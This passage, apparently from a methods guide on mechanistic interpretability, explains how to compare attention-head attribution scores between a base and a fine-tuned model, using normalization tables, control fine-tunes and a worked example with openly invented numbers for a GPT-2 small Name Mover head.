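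The floor is probably too low. The feature extractor, trained on the unedited model, became noticeably less accurate on the edited prompts but not on the control prompts, so some features may have passed because the measurement got worse where the edit took effect. Interventions gave mixed support. Activating the top 5% of the surviving new features raised the new answer's logit by 8.16, against 4.94 for an equal number of features chosen by influence alone. Choosing by influence alone worked better for suppressing the old answer.

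For a fine-tuned model, the closest equivalent is a set of control fine-tunes that use the same base model, learning rate and number of steps, but data that should not affect the behaviour. Baroni and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning as a control in this way. It is better to run several controls. With ten, the probability that the real change exceeds all of them by chance is 1 in 11, assuming the real run is otherwise just like the controls. A researcher who picks the head that changed most out of 144 needs to compare it with the head that changed most in each control run, rather than with the same head.

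### Normalizations against confounds

The table shows whether an unchanged head's normalized score stays the same. Residual scaling applies to raw projections, the shared unembedding vector applies to single-token scores, and sharper attention applies to gradient estimates. The write-and-erase pair consists of two other heads. In the last column, the contributions of all components grow equally, which is a real change that a researcher might want to detect.

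| Normalization | Residual scaling | Shared unembedding vector | Logit scaling | Raised shared norm | Write-and-erase pair | Sharper attention | Equal real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes | Detected |
| Share of logit difference | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Hidden |
| Share of clean-to-corrupted gap | Same | Changes | Same | Same if equal on both prompts | Same or nearly | Changes | Hidden |
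| Share of absolute sum | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Hidden |
| Rank or percentile | Same | Can change | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Hidden |
| Symmetric index or RelIE, unscaled | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes | Detected |
| Symmetric index or RelIE, after dividing by the gap | Same | Changes | Same | Same if equal on both prompts | Same or nearly | Changes | Hidden |

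No normalization removes the effect of sharper attention. In the earlier example, the clean-to-corrupted gap is 6 in both checkpoints. The S-Inhibition head's exact share rises from 48% to 50%, while its attribution patching share falls from 7% to 0.3%. A RelIE computed from these first-order scores would be about 0.04, which would assign the head to the earlier checkpoint.

Logit scaling and equal real growth in all components' effects change the scores in the same way, so any method that removes one also hides the other. Telling them apart requires inspecting the weights or scoring both checkpoints with a common readout.

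### A comparison of two checkpoints from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects, before looking at any scores, that fine-tuning strengthened one Name Mover head in GPT-2 small. The researcher uses 400 pairs of two-name prompts, swapping the names in the corrupted version, and processes both checkpoints' weights the same way. The results are invented and averaged over all pairs, and patching effects are measured as decreases in the logit difference.

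| Measurement | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, clean prompt | 3.60 | 5.85 |
| Clean-to-corrupted gap | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| DLA | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Attribution patching | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Exact patching | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Attribution patching, share of gap | 26% | 25% |
| Exact patching, share of gap | 29% | 34% |
| Exact patching, share of absolute sum | 25% | 28% |
| Rank among 144 heads | 1 | 1 |

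The head's raw scores nearly doubled, while the gap grew by a factor of 1.625. If the head's exact effect had grown by the same factor, it would have risen from 2.1 to 3.4, so about 1.3 of its actual increase of 1.9 matches the general growth. Dividing the exact effects by the gap lowers the symmetric index from 0.31 to 0.08.

For the remaining change, the head's share fell slightly under attribution patching but rose by 5 percentage points under exact patching. The researcher discards the attribution patching estimates, since exact patching of one head takes little compute. The head's rank could not have risen, but its share of the absolute sum also rose, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of denominator.

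Weaker backup heads could produce the same rise. To check, the researcher repeats the patching with all later components and the normalization scale frozen. The head's effect is now 2.4 in the base model and 4.5 in the fine-tuned one, or 33% and 38% of the gap. The rise is again 5 points, so backup heads don't explain it. Restricting the comparison to pairs that both checkpoints answer correctly gives 30% and 35%.

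Resampling the prompt pairs puts the rise between 4 and 6 points. Ten control fine-tunes on unrelated text, with the same learning rate and number of steps, changed this head's share by −1.8 to +2.2 points. The largest change in any head across the controls was 4.6 points, so the result would still stand even if the researcher had picked the head after seeing the scores.

To find the source, the researcher scores both checkpoints with the base model's readout and normalization scale. The head's DLA then rises only from 1.2 to 1.5. The base model's version of the head also scores 1.5 when run on the fine-tuned model's activations, and its attention to the right name rises from 80% to 87.5%. The rise to 1.5 therefore does not require any change in the head's own weights.

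The researcher can write: "On these prompts, the head's patching effect rose from 2.1 to 4.0 logits, and about 70% of the increase matched a general growth in the model's logit differences. As a share of the logit difference, the effect rose from 29% to 34%, a larger rise than in any of ten control fine-tunes. This relative rise came from changes in the head's inputs, which made it attend more to the correct name." The measurements would not support claiming that fine-tuning doubled the head's role or taught the head to do something new.
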